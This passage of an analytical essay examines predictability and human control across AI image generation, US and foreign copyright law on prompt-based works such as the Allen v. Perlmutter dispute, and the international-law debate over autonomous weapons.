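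Suppose one picture shows the boots several sizes too big. The user wanted a joke, but the boots remind them of a child in a parent's shoes, and they decide that the picture should be about growing up. Their next prompts ask for a hallway with an adult's coat on a hook, and they reject funnier pictures that no longer fit. Nobody, including the user, could have predicted the final picture from the first prompt, but the user's judgement shaped it much more than it shaped the first picture of the cat.

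Cao calls this kind of control dynamic-reflexive tracking and sets four conditions for it:

- Diachronic reason formation means that the creator's reasons can form and change over the course of the work. The user began with a joke and ended with a theme.
- Reflective uptake means that the creator evaluates such changes and accepts or rejects them, instead of drifting with whatever the system produces. Creators don't have to put this into words. A feeling that "something is wrong here" is enough if it consistently guides their choices.
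- Trajectory efficacy means that the new reasons change what happens next. This excludes creators who look at a lucky result and decide that they had intended it all along.
- Contestability and redirection mean that rejecting an output changes the later ones, and that the creator can start in a direction the system never offered.

Cao also keeps a minimal version of tracing, which requires that someone understand what the AI contributed and be able to answer for the key choices. Even then, the conditions don't fully establish authorship, and Cao doesn't offer them as a legal test of copyright.

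On this view, surprise can serve control, because it gives the creator something new to judge. Cao worries more about systems that become good at predicting their users. In what Cao calls a preference-locking loop, a platform learns what someone has liked, produces more of it, records that the person accepts it, and gets better at repeating it. The system may have learned that a user liked blue in the past, which is different from responding to the user's reason for wanting blue in this work. The pictures probably also become easier for the user to predict, so a test that measured only how well the user predicts them would show an improvement while the user's choices narrowed.

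Cao presents the loop as a risk and doesn't measure how often it occurs. Cao accepts that personalisation can also help people express themselves, provided it leaves room for surprise and changes of direction.

Surprise helps only people who can still reject the output. An artist who doesn't foresee the picture still has to foresee roughly what a correction will do, because redirection works only if an objection makes a reasonably stable difference to what the system produces next. Cao finds that current systems often don't respond this reliably. Users can correct them only by typing another request, the response to a correction is unstable, and a rejected style may keep coming back.

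### Whose reasons, and how reliably

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons a system should follow. Their definition requires only that the reasons be human, and the relevant ones may be those of designers or legislators. Kozlovski imagines the passenger of a self-driving car who wants to be home in time for a football match and doesn't mind going slightly over the speed limit, though other road users may mind a great deal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people have to decide whose reasons count separately for each kind of system. A car, for example, should always obey traffic law, but need not follow a driver's idiosyncratic reading of it. This is sensible, but it means that two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is under meaningful human control.

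Veluwenkamp finds a further ambiguity in the word "reasons". If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes that it will rain and doesn't want to get wet, that is her motivating reason. If it isn't going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, meaning that no fact counts in favour of taking it. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because theories of responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's concern responsiveness to good reasons, which manipulated people fail to recognise. But on some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. A system that tracks them may therefore behave very well without its behaviour showing that any particular person is in control.

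Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from people's roles. The head of the research group has a reason to protect her students' time because she supervises them, and a reason to keep manuscripts confidential because her institution requires it. An agent that responds to those reasons is responding to hers. Baum and colleagues concede that the theory then applies only where somebody holds such a role. The head of the group also still has to settle conflicts between her roles, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

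Kozlovski's own objection is that reasons may not single out one best action. If two job applicants are equally suitable, a hiring system that recommends either of them may have responded to every relevant reason. Someone who knew all the reasons could predict that the system would recommend one of the two, but not which one. The same problem arises constantly with generative models, since many pictures fit almost any prompt. Cao's theory suggests a partial answer, because a creator can form a further reason after seeing the options. This works only if someone looks at the options before the system acts.

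A system might also track reasons by luck. Nozick's conditions deal with much of this problem, because a system that is right only by luck would have been wrong in slightly different circumstances. But people can't observe what would have happened, so they have to test more cases. The wolf detector would pass any test in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. To find the flaw, a tester has to think of trying a husky in snow, which requires some foresight about how the system might fail.

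Baum and colleagues accept that luck can also affect whether a person's written reasons cover the cases that arise. They argue that the person is answerable either way, and that luck affects only whether they can justify or excuse what happened. They acknowledge that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control, but think their requirements make the illusion easier to detect.

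None of these theories specifies how reliable the tracking must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system must respond to the relevant reasons on a sufficient number of occasions, and that people may need to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. A care robot, for instance, should be more responsive to a user's distress than a service robot in a shop. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness of words such as "sufficient" as essential, because different settings require different amounts of knowledge and power. They do not specify how much is enough in any given setting. Cao offers no measurement scale either, but suggests that researchers could develop one from version histories, records of rejected outputs and evidence of whether a change of direction altered the work.

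The variety of uses is a good argument against a single threshold, but each use can still have its own, and a court or safety inspector needs one to decide whether a particular arrangement is good enough. The theories at least suggest what to test. Tracking concerns what would happen if the reasons were different, so an examiner can change one reason, keep everything else the same and see whether the output changes. With a generative model, a single comparison proves little, because two runs of the same prompt also differ. The examiner has to run both versions many times and check whether changing the reason shifts the outputs by more than chance would.

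## Copyright: does the user control the expression?

The question of control is narrower in copyright law than in theories of meaningful human control, because copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. Anyone may paint a cat reading a newspaper, but not by copying the particular cat, chair and lamplight in another painter's version. A person can therefore choose a picture's subject, and later be held responsible for the picture, without having controlled its expression.

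US copyright law requires little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that even a slight amount is enough, but that hard work can't replace it. The US Copyright Office, which registers copyright claims, objects that a machine supplied most of the expression in Jason Allen's picture. It has never called the picture too ordinary to protect.

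### Cameras, sculptors and printers

American courts had to separate a person's contribution from a machine's as early as 1884. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, a company accused of copying a photograph argued that photographs have no human author because a camera makes them. The Supreme Court held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was the picture's author because it showed his choices. He had posed the sitter, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression he wanted.

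Later cases concerned people who had someone else do the work. *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), or *CCNV*, arose from a sculpture that a non-profit organisation had conceived and an artist had designed and made. The Supreme Court held that the artist was an author, and that authors are generally the people who turn an idea into "a fixed, tangible expression". The U.S. Copyright Office interprets an appeal court's ruling in the same dispute to mean that the organisation's detailed suggestions and directions were only ideas. Other courts ruled similarly in the cases of a woman who told programmers what tasks their software should perform and a builder who supplied a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings.

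In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), by contrast, an appeal court held that the client could be the author. Andrien had assembled a set of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them, including the scales, street names and diving sites. He didn't operate the press, but the printer only had to transcribe what he had already decided. The court added that when somebody else carries out the work, the process must be "rote or mechanical".

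None of these rulings depended on whether the client could predict the result. But a client with the kind of control they required can usually predict it. Andrien could picture his map before the printer began because he had already made the choices that mattered, while the builder could not picture the drawings as exactly because someone else still had choices to make. Being able to predict the result isn't enough, though. A patron who has commissioned ten portraits from the same painter may predict the eleventh quite well without being its author.

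### The Copyright Office on prompts

The Office applied these cases to generative AI in its January 2025 report. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output.

A user could be the author of an AI system's output if the system merely transcribed the user's expression, as Andrien's printer did. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that AI might someday work like that, but it found that current systems determine some of the expression themselves, so a prompt is more like an instruction to a commissioned artist. The Office considers the user worse off than a patron in one respect, because a patron can oversee, direct and understand what a human artist contributes.

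The Office illustrated this with its prompt for the cat with the pipe. The prompt also asked for fog, a storm, soft light, a centred composition and highly detailed wood. Google's chatbot Gemini left out the wooden surroundings and filled in whatever the prompt had left open. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different picture of a cat in a storm. The Office took the variety of outputs that one prompt can produce as a further sign that users lack control.

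In the Copyright Office's view, repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't strengthen the user's claim to copyright. The effort is irrelevant under *Feist*, and a revised prompt works in much the same way as the first. The Office compares this to "re-rolling" the dice, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

Several commenters objected that authors have always used chance. Jackson Pollock didn't control exactly where his paint landed, and a photographer who leaves a camera in the wild doesn't decide when an animal will walk past. The Office replied that both are still mainly responsible for turning the idea into expression. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the depth of texture, and placed each addition with his own movements. The photographer chose the angle, location, speed and exposure. The Office agreed with the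 Kernochan Center, a research centre on law and the arts, that some randomness is compatible with authorship if the author can "constrain or channel" the process. It wrote that authorship depends on "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

### Variation as evidence about control

That sentence does not fit well with the Office's use of the second cat picture as evidence about control, because running a prompt twice tests how predictable the picture is from the prompt.

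The two positions are partly compatible. If the same prompt produces a grey cat in one run and a white cat in the next, the prompt can't have determined the colour, whatever anyone expected. But with a fixed seed, the prompt would produce the same grey cat every time, and the user would have no more control over its colour than before. An applicant therefore can't establish control just by showing that a picture is reproducible.

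The inference also applies to only one feature at a time. If the colour changes between runs and the robe doesn't, the user didn't control the colour but may have controlled the robe. The Office reasons in roughly this way about wildlife photographers. A camera beside a water hole might catch a fox on Monday and a deer on Tuesday, so its owner didn't determine the animal. But the Office bases the copyright mainly on the angle, exposure and other settings, which are the same on both nights. By the same reasoning, the person who wrote the cat prompt should get credit for whatever the prompt caused the two cat pictures to share.

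The Office answers that such features are only ideas. Its argument therefore depends mainly on the distinction between ideas and expression, and the variation shows only that the more specific features came from the system. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief that the government filed in Allen's lawsuit, gives a clearer example. Midjourney produced twelve pictures from the prompt "celadon owl pitcher". All twelve show a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, as the prompt specified, but those features are too general to count as expression. The features specific enough to count, such as the pitcher's exact shape, the shade of green and the colour of the owl's eyes, differ between the pictures.

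A longer prompt could determine more of the image. Sarony's choice of costume, accessories and light helped to make him an author, and the cat prompt also specified a costume, accessories and light. But Sarony arranged particular draperies on a particular person, whereas "a robe" could be any robe. A user could describe the robe's folds, though. The U.S. Copyright Office concedes that highly detailed prompts could contain expressive elements, but objects that these prompts don't control how the system processes those elements. For such prompts, its conclusion depends on the factual claim that current systems don't follow detailed instructions closely enough.

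Two pictures from one prompt are weak evidence for that claim, although commenters also supplied detailed prompts whose outputs left out requested elements and added unrequested ones. The claim may also become outdated. The Office says that it might reach a different conclusion if systems give users more control, but that its present conclusion might become stronger if systems rewrite prompts more on their own.

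Unlike someone writing prompts, Pollock moved the paint himself and could see each layer before adding the next. Physical execution can't be essential, because Andrien never operated the press. The chance to correct the work as it develops better explains the difference, and the Office gives it weight. Midjourney lets users mark one region of a picture and regenerate only that region from a new prompt. In its demonstration, a trail through a meadow becomes a stream. The Office accepts that such tools can let users control the selection and placement of individual elements, and that some of the results will qualify for copyright. Users still can't predict exactly what the stream will look like, but they can keep the parts they like and replace the others.

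### A foreseeable range of outputs

Some commenters wanted predictability to count, including the Digital Media Licensing Association, a trade group. It argued that foreseeability may bear on authorship where the user's prompt leads to "a limited range of specific expressive output that is objectively foreseeable". On this view, a reasonable person in the user's position could have predicted the range of possible pictures, though not necessarily the exact one. One of the association's examples is an artist who gives a system an original illustration and asks it to change the colours. The artist can't predict every pixel but knows most of what will be in the picture.

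The U.S. Copyright Office quoted this view when it explained why users have a better claim if they supply their own work as well as a prompt. In its example, *Rose Enigma*, the artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand and gave the drawing to an AI system with a prompt for a photorealistic young cyborg woman with flowers coming out of her head. The output kept the outline of the mask, the positions of the nose and mouth, the arrangement of the stems and the four leaves. The Office registered the picture in 2023, but only for the human work that was "clearly perceptible" in it. Kashtanova had disclaimed the rest, including the realistic lips and rosebuds and the background lighting.

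The Office refused to register *Suryast*, a photograph that an AI program had reworked in the style of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. It found that the applicant had too little creative control over the program and that the output didn't clearly show the original photograph.

To apply the Office's test, an examiner compares the drawing with the output to see what has survived, which requires no prediction. Under a foreseeability test, the examiner would instead start from the input and ask what outputs it was likely to produce. Both tests favour Kashtanova, but they would sometimes give different results. Suppose a system usually scrambles the drawings it receives, and one comes through intact by luck. Nobody could have foreseen this, but the output still contains the drawing, and the artist presumably keeps the copyright in it. Conversely, someone who asks for the French flag gets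 a completely foreseeable picture that contains no expression of their own. So authorship doesn't always require foreseeability, and foreseeable features support a claim only if the user contributed them.

Foreseeability could still help with long prompts, where an examiner has no drawing to compare with the output. If fifty runs of a prompt all showed the unusual pose, the background and the arrangement of objects that the user had described, that would be good evidence that those features came from the user. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued in their comments that a user should be the author if the instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect the user's original conception. The Office's general conclusion about prompts leaves little room for such evidence, although it also says it decides each case on its facts.

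The results of such a test would depend on the medium. A writer who uploads a first-person story and asks for it in the third person can predict almost every word. Someone who describes a song to a music generator can predict much less of the result. Udio, one such generator, tells users that "the same text describes an infinite number" of possible tracks.

### Allen v. Perlmutter

The highest court to rule on AI authorship so far has dealt only with a picture that had no human author. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture that he attributed to a system called the Creativity Machine. His application described the picture as created "autonomously by machine", according to the law firm Reed Smith. A federal appeal court held in 2025 that US copyright requires a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. That left open how far people can claim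 copyright in works they generate with AI. *Allen v. Perlmutter* may provide guidance on this question, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022, and it won first place in the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair. He applied to register it that September without mentioning AI. The U.S. Copyright Office learned from national press coverage that he had used Midjourney, and asked him how he had made the picture. By his account, he entered at least 624 prompts, and Midjourney produced a grid of four pictures for each, or at least 2,496 in all. He picked one, had Midjourney make four variations with a similar style and composition, and chose again. He then edited the result in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

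The Office was willing to consider registering Allen's own edits if he disclaimed the image Midjourney generated. He declined, so the main dispute is whether he is the author of that image. The Office refused registration in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, according to the law firm McBrayer, and Allen sued in September 2024.

Allen's motion of August 2025 relies on *Feist* and *Sarony*, according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). Allen says he had a specific picture in mind and revised his prompts until he got it, which he considers far more than the slight creativity the law requires. He accuses the Copyright Office of trying to "police a creator's methods". He also argues that unintended and unforeseen results are central to the creative process, and that the Office's test, if applied consistently, would invalidate the copyright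 in many registered works.

The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that authors can use machines, that they need not do the physical work, and that randomness alone does not bar registration. But it argues that the randomness matters because it shows how much of the expression came from Midjourney. According to Midjourney's instructions, "anything you leave out will be randomized", and a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake. When someone asked for a happy white bunny with low ears, Midjourney's four pictures included bunnies with upright ears, one with a single ear and one that looked miserable. The Office adds that no written description could cover everything in a picture as complex as Allen's, so Midjourney must have supplied the rest.

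That is true, but photographers also have no control over much of what they capture, and they keep the copyright in what they contribute. In *Harney v. Sony* (2013), which both sides cite, the court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback didn't cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The Office cites the case to show that authors can claim only their own contributions. It could equally support giving Allen copyright in whatever features he can show his prompts determined.

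Allen has made this hard to show by refusing to disclose his prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. As a result, nobody else can rerun his last prompt to see which features persist, and the Office had to argue from other people's prompts, some only a few words long.

The brief also restates the point about dice more technically. The Office argues that nothing in the record shows that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that Allen could only accept a whole picture or try again. But he saw earlier results before he wrote later prompts, much as Ashby's driver sees the verge before turning the wheel. By the Office's own account, he also used a feature that based new pictures on one he had chosen, whereas a dice player can't ask for a roll similar to the last one. This doesn't prove that Allen controlled the expression. Cao's account of authorship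 would require evidence that Allen's changes of mind altered the pictures that followed, and there is little such evidence without the prompts.

### Choosing a picture and making one

Allen also argues that an author can adopt results that were outside their control. Lawyers call this authorship by adoption and trace it to *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a dispute over engravings based on old paintings. The court remarked that bad eyesight or a clap of thunder might cause a copyist to make an accidental variation, and that the copyist "may adopt it as his". The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the remark was not part of the ruling, and that the accident still happens to the copyist's own work, whereas Allen is trying to adopt expression that came from somewhere else.

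Before the 2025 report, commenters disagreed about whether repeated prompting gives a user control over the expression. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared someone who keeps prompting until the output is right to a painter who keeps dabbing paint on the canvas until it matches their vision. The Authors Guild compared the same person to someone spinning a roulette wheel. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, argued that someone who goes into a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset, with trees in the distance, doesn't become the author of the one they find.

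Allen did more than the gallery visitor, because the paintings were there before the visitor arrived, while Midjourney made its pictures in response to Allen's requests. A commission is a closer comparison, but it does little to support his claim to authorship. The builder who approved the architectural drawings wasn't their author, and a collector who rejects several attempts before accepting a painting isn't its author.

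By selecting, Allen completely controlled which picture he submitted and considerably influenced what it looked like, although choosing one picture out of 2,496 conveys at most about 11 bits of information. But US copyright depends on who made the expression, and someone can veto any of the pictures without having made them. Allen partly accepts this, conceding that picking a shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

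Allen filed his final reply on 27 February 2026. McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year, but the case was still pending on 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

A ruling may settle less than artists hope. The court is reviewing the U.S. Copyright Office's refusal, which the Office argues should stand unless it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The Office also says that the case doesn't concern the image models released since early 2025, which let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. With those models, an earlier request can clearly affect a later picture, so the comparison with dice is much weaker.

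### Broader and narrower rules

Some comments to the U.S. Copyright Office in effect objected to any general rule about prompts. The Motion Picture Association predicted that prompts could become detailed enough to provide the substance of an output, and warned against a rule that prompts can never establish authorship. Van Lindberg, another commenter, argued that the process involves randomness but the output itself isn't random. The Intellectual Property Owners Association pointed out that a user who asks Midjourney for a city under water will get one.

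The underwater city doesn't help the critics much, because it is only an idea. The Motion Picture Association's objection is stronger, and even the Authors Guild accepted that a prompt may, in rare cases, be detailed enough to support copyright in the output. The Office's evidence would justify a presumption against people who supply only prompts. An applicant could try to rebut that presumption by disclosing the prompt and running it many times. A rebuttable presumption would fit the Office's commitment to judging each case on its facts better than a general conclusion does.

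Other countries give prompting more weight, as the Office's survey of foreign law shows. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held in Li v. Liu that a person who had made a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion was its author. The court reasoned that the user had selected more than 150 prompts and later made adjustments, so the picture was an intellectual achievement that reflected the user's personal expression. The decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

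The Beijing court agreed with the Americans that only a human can be an author, but it counted as authorship roughly what the US Copyright Office calls re-rolling. For the court, it was enough that the picture reflected the user's choices. The US Office also requires that the user, not the system, determined the expressive elements. Many pictures would pass the court's test but fail the Office's, and neither test requires the user to have predicted the final picture.

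| Jurisdiction | What can support a claim |
|---|---|
| United States (Copyright Office, 2025) | The user's own work visible in the output, creative edits, or creative arrangement, but not prompts alone |
| China (Beijing Internet Court, 2023) | Choosing prompts, followed by adjustments |
| Japan (official guidelines, 2024) | The amount and content of the prompts, the number of attempts, selection among outputs, and later edits |
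| South Korea (official guide, 2023) | A creative contribution to the form of expression, such as edits or a creative arrangement |
| United Kingdom (Act of 1988) | Making the arrangements necessary for a computer-generated work |

Japan's guidelines take into account how many attempts the user made and whether the user selected among the outputs. The US Office considers these insufficient, however many attempts the user makes. Read literally, the British statute is the most generous of the five. It protects computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as the author. That person would need neither to control the expression nor to be able to foresee it. But when the British government reviewed the provision in 2022, it found no case in which a court had applied it to AI.

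## Autonomous weapons: can the user limit the effects?

Unlike a copyright examiner, who judges a picture that already exists, a commander who launches a weapon that picks its own targets has to judge the attack before anyone knows what it will hit. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, requires the commander to foresee the effects well enough to keep them within lawful limits, but not to predict the exact target. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules to ensure this.

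### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated it. Its sensors measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radar signals. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon strikes.

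A weapon can meet this definition without containing any AI. A landmine does, because the pressure of a foot or wheel sets it off and nobody makes a decision at that moment. So do some guns that ships use against incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect a target. The definition excludes drones that only navigate by themselves and software that recommends targets, however heavily people rely on its recommendations.

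Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons other than mines quite cautiously. They typically aim these weapons at missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and an operator can nearly always intervene. The ICRC fears that these habits are weakening as militaries develop swarms, add AI to targeting and use loitering munitions against more kinds of target.

### The rules of attack

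The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always qualifies, but a civilian bus qualifies only while the enemy is using it, for example to carry soldiers to the front, and an hour later it may be carrying civilians again. People can change status within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it and fire.

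The commander therefore has to foresee what in the area could match the target profile, and whether each match would be a lawful target when the weapon struck it. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon without knowing whether something other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids.

The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to forecast both the harm and the advantage. The harm includes reasonably foreseeable indirect effects, such as deaths in a hospital that loses its electricity. A commander who doesn't know where a strike will happen can't count the people beside the target, but may be able to establish that nobody lives in the area. The military advantage can change,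 since destroying a radar achieves little once the aircraft it threatened have left. Some states weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong together, as when several loitering munitions attack the radars of one air-defence system, but otherwise wants each expected strike assessed separately.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. This duty continues after launch, so attackers must keep watching what happens even if their forecast was good. The ICRC argues that they can't excuse a missing precaution by saying their weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene. If they could feasibly have used a slower weapon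 that gave someone time to spare civilians, the law may have required them to use it.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because humans must make the legal assessment and nobody has to intervene afterwards. On this view, the commander must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful throughout the area and time in which the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

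The commander has to forecast a set of possible outcomes instead of a single one. Suppose six enemy radars stand on a plateau with nobody living nearby. If all six are lawful targets, the commander can let the weapon select which one to strike. If a civilian weather radar on the plateau also matches the target profile, then on the ICRC's view the commander can't launch the weapon there, even though it would probably hit one of the enemy radars.

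Taken literally, "any and all" would rule out every weapon, since any weapon can malfunction. Elsewhere the ICRC asks only that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". This standard is more realistic, but it doesn't specify how much risk of an unlawful strike is reasonable.

### Predictable function and predictable effects

In a 2019 paper on the technical aspects of human control, the ICRC defined predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use and what effects will result. Reliability is how consistently the weapon functions as intended. A type of shell that fails to explode one time in ten is unreliable, but a gunner who knows the failure rate can plan around it. A sensor may respond to the same signal every time, but a user who doesn't know what else gives off that signal can't predict what the weapon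 will hit.

Landmines show why the definition needs to mention effects as well as functioning. A mine functions predictably: it explodes when something heavy enough presses on it. But the soldier who buries it can't predict or control whether another soldier or a child will step on it, perhaps years later.

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, and for restrictions on the rest. It set out the legal argument in a paper in October 2025 and posted a lightly revised version in March 2026. The argument starts from existing law, which prohibits weapons that users can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. If a user can't understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, the ICRC considers its use "tantamount to blind firing".

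Some of the unpredictability the ICRC describes comes from the weapon itself. Its software may be too opaque for anyone to tell what it responds to. The weapon may keep learning after activation and no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests. In a swarm, simple machines reacting to one another may produce behaviour that none would show alone.

The battlefield is another source of unpredictability. Civilians may arrive after launch, weather or darkness may degrade a sensor, and two autonomous systems may react to each other in ways neither side planned. The enemy also has good reason to hack the weapon or feed it false signals. The ICRC therefore considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Tests can show how a weapon performed against known methods of interference, but not how it will perform against new ones.

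The ICRC's argument about swarms seems to put too much weight on uncertainty. The ICRC says that people can know a complex swarm's performance only as a set of probabilities tied to the surroundings they expect, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. But gunners also know only the probabilities of where a shell will land. They can use artillery lawfully because they have measured how widely the shells scatter, and because the scatter centres on a point they chose. Probabilities are a problem if nobody has measured them, or if they depend on surroundings the commander can't anticipate. Both may well be true of swarms, and they are better reasons for a ban than uncertainty alone.

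### How limits make effects foreseeable

Commanders can often make a weapon's effects easier to foresee by restricting where and how they use it, without changing its software. In Ashby's terms, they reduce the variety of disturbances instead of adding responses. The ICRC wants a treaty to require such restrictions even for weapons predictable enough to fall outside its proposed ban.

| Limit | What the commander has less need to predict |
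|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Whether soldiers or civilians are using a vehicle when the weapon strikes |
| A small area | What else the weapon might come across |
| A short period | How the area will change after launch |
| A fixed number of strikes | How far repeated errors could add up |
| Only places without civilians | Who will be next to the target |
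| A supervisor who can stop the weapon | Changes that the supervisor can notice and act on in time |

Suppose a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. If it searches a remote valley for an hour and two civilian vehicles drive past, the chance of a wrongful strike is about 0.2 percent. If it searches the outskirts of a town for six hours and meets 500 civilian vehicles an hour, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The commander can be fairly sure of the effects only in the valley, even though the software is the same in both places.

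The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. If the weapon misidentifies one make of lorry every time, it may strike one lorry after another in a town where that make is common. A limit on the number of strikes helps most here, because it limits the harm even from an error that nobody thought to look for.

Limiting the type of target addresses a different kind of error. The ICRC compares a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine with one meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but the second may hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks. Better sensors won't help much if the trucks are identical and only the passengers differ.

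Earlier treaties set similar limits. A 1907 convention required some sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 1996 rules on landmines included fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay active, but most states found these insufficient for anti-personnel mines and banned them the following year. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each one can detect and engage a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

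The limits have to match current conditions on the battlefield. Refugees may take a road through a valley that was empty when the limits were set, and a map of civilian homes is useful only if it is up to date. Limits can also reduce military advantage, since an enemy may move its radars into towns precisely because autonomous weapons can't be used there. The ICRC accepts that, even when a weapon is predictable and used only against objects, its user knows less about the attack than someone who chooses a particular target at a particular time.

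### The American standard

US policy focuses more on the person's judgement than on what that person must be able to foresee. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for testing to show that the weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by the end of September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by The Washington Post.

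The word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgement to vary with the weapon. Nobody could approve every shot from a gun that has seconds to stop a missile, so the crew uses its judgement earlier, when it decides to switch the gun to automatic. An officer who releases a loitering munition over a city should use much more judgement.

But people can exercise judgement on poor information. Two officers might both think carefully before launching the same weapon, while only one of them knows that its sensor confuses ambulances with troop carriers. This difference matters under the ICRC's standard, because the user must be able to predict the weapon's effects. It doesn't clearly matter under the American phrase, unless a judgement made in ignorance counts as inappropriate. In practice the two standards are closer than this suggests, because the rules of attack bind American commanders regardless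 of the directive, and the required tests produce some of the knowledge that the ICRC wants commanders to have.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 an expert group, the GGE on LAWS, drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft dated 18 December, would have banned using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. Under the draft, states were also to make sure that the people responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

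That draft required foresight without using the word "predictable". A July 2026 version kept the ban and added requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted governments to keep these as a baseline. It also regretted that this version didn't ban weapons that target people, and that negotiators had removed a rule restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

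In the last hours of the talks, on the night of 4 September, the United States and Russia insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text no longer mentions any of the four added properties. The two governments also forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites The Washington Post.

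Part of the foresight requirement remained after the words were removed. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the result a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. He said that the text still requires human judgement and control, and that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. A commander who understands the likely effects has much of what the ICRC means by predictability. But a duty to understand a weapon is weaker than a duty to make it predictable, because someone can understand that a weapon behaves erratically.

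Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to keep humans in control. This position partly overlaps with the ICRC's. The ICRC also bases its objection to unpredictable weapons on existing law, and thinks that rigorous legal reviews of new weapons should already impose many of the limits it wants. The two differ on whether existing law is enough. The ICRC points out that governments disagree about what the law requires, so each can approve a weapon by its own interpretation. A treaty could settle at least some of those disagreements, but only for the states that joined it.

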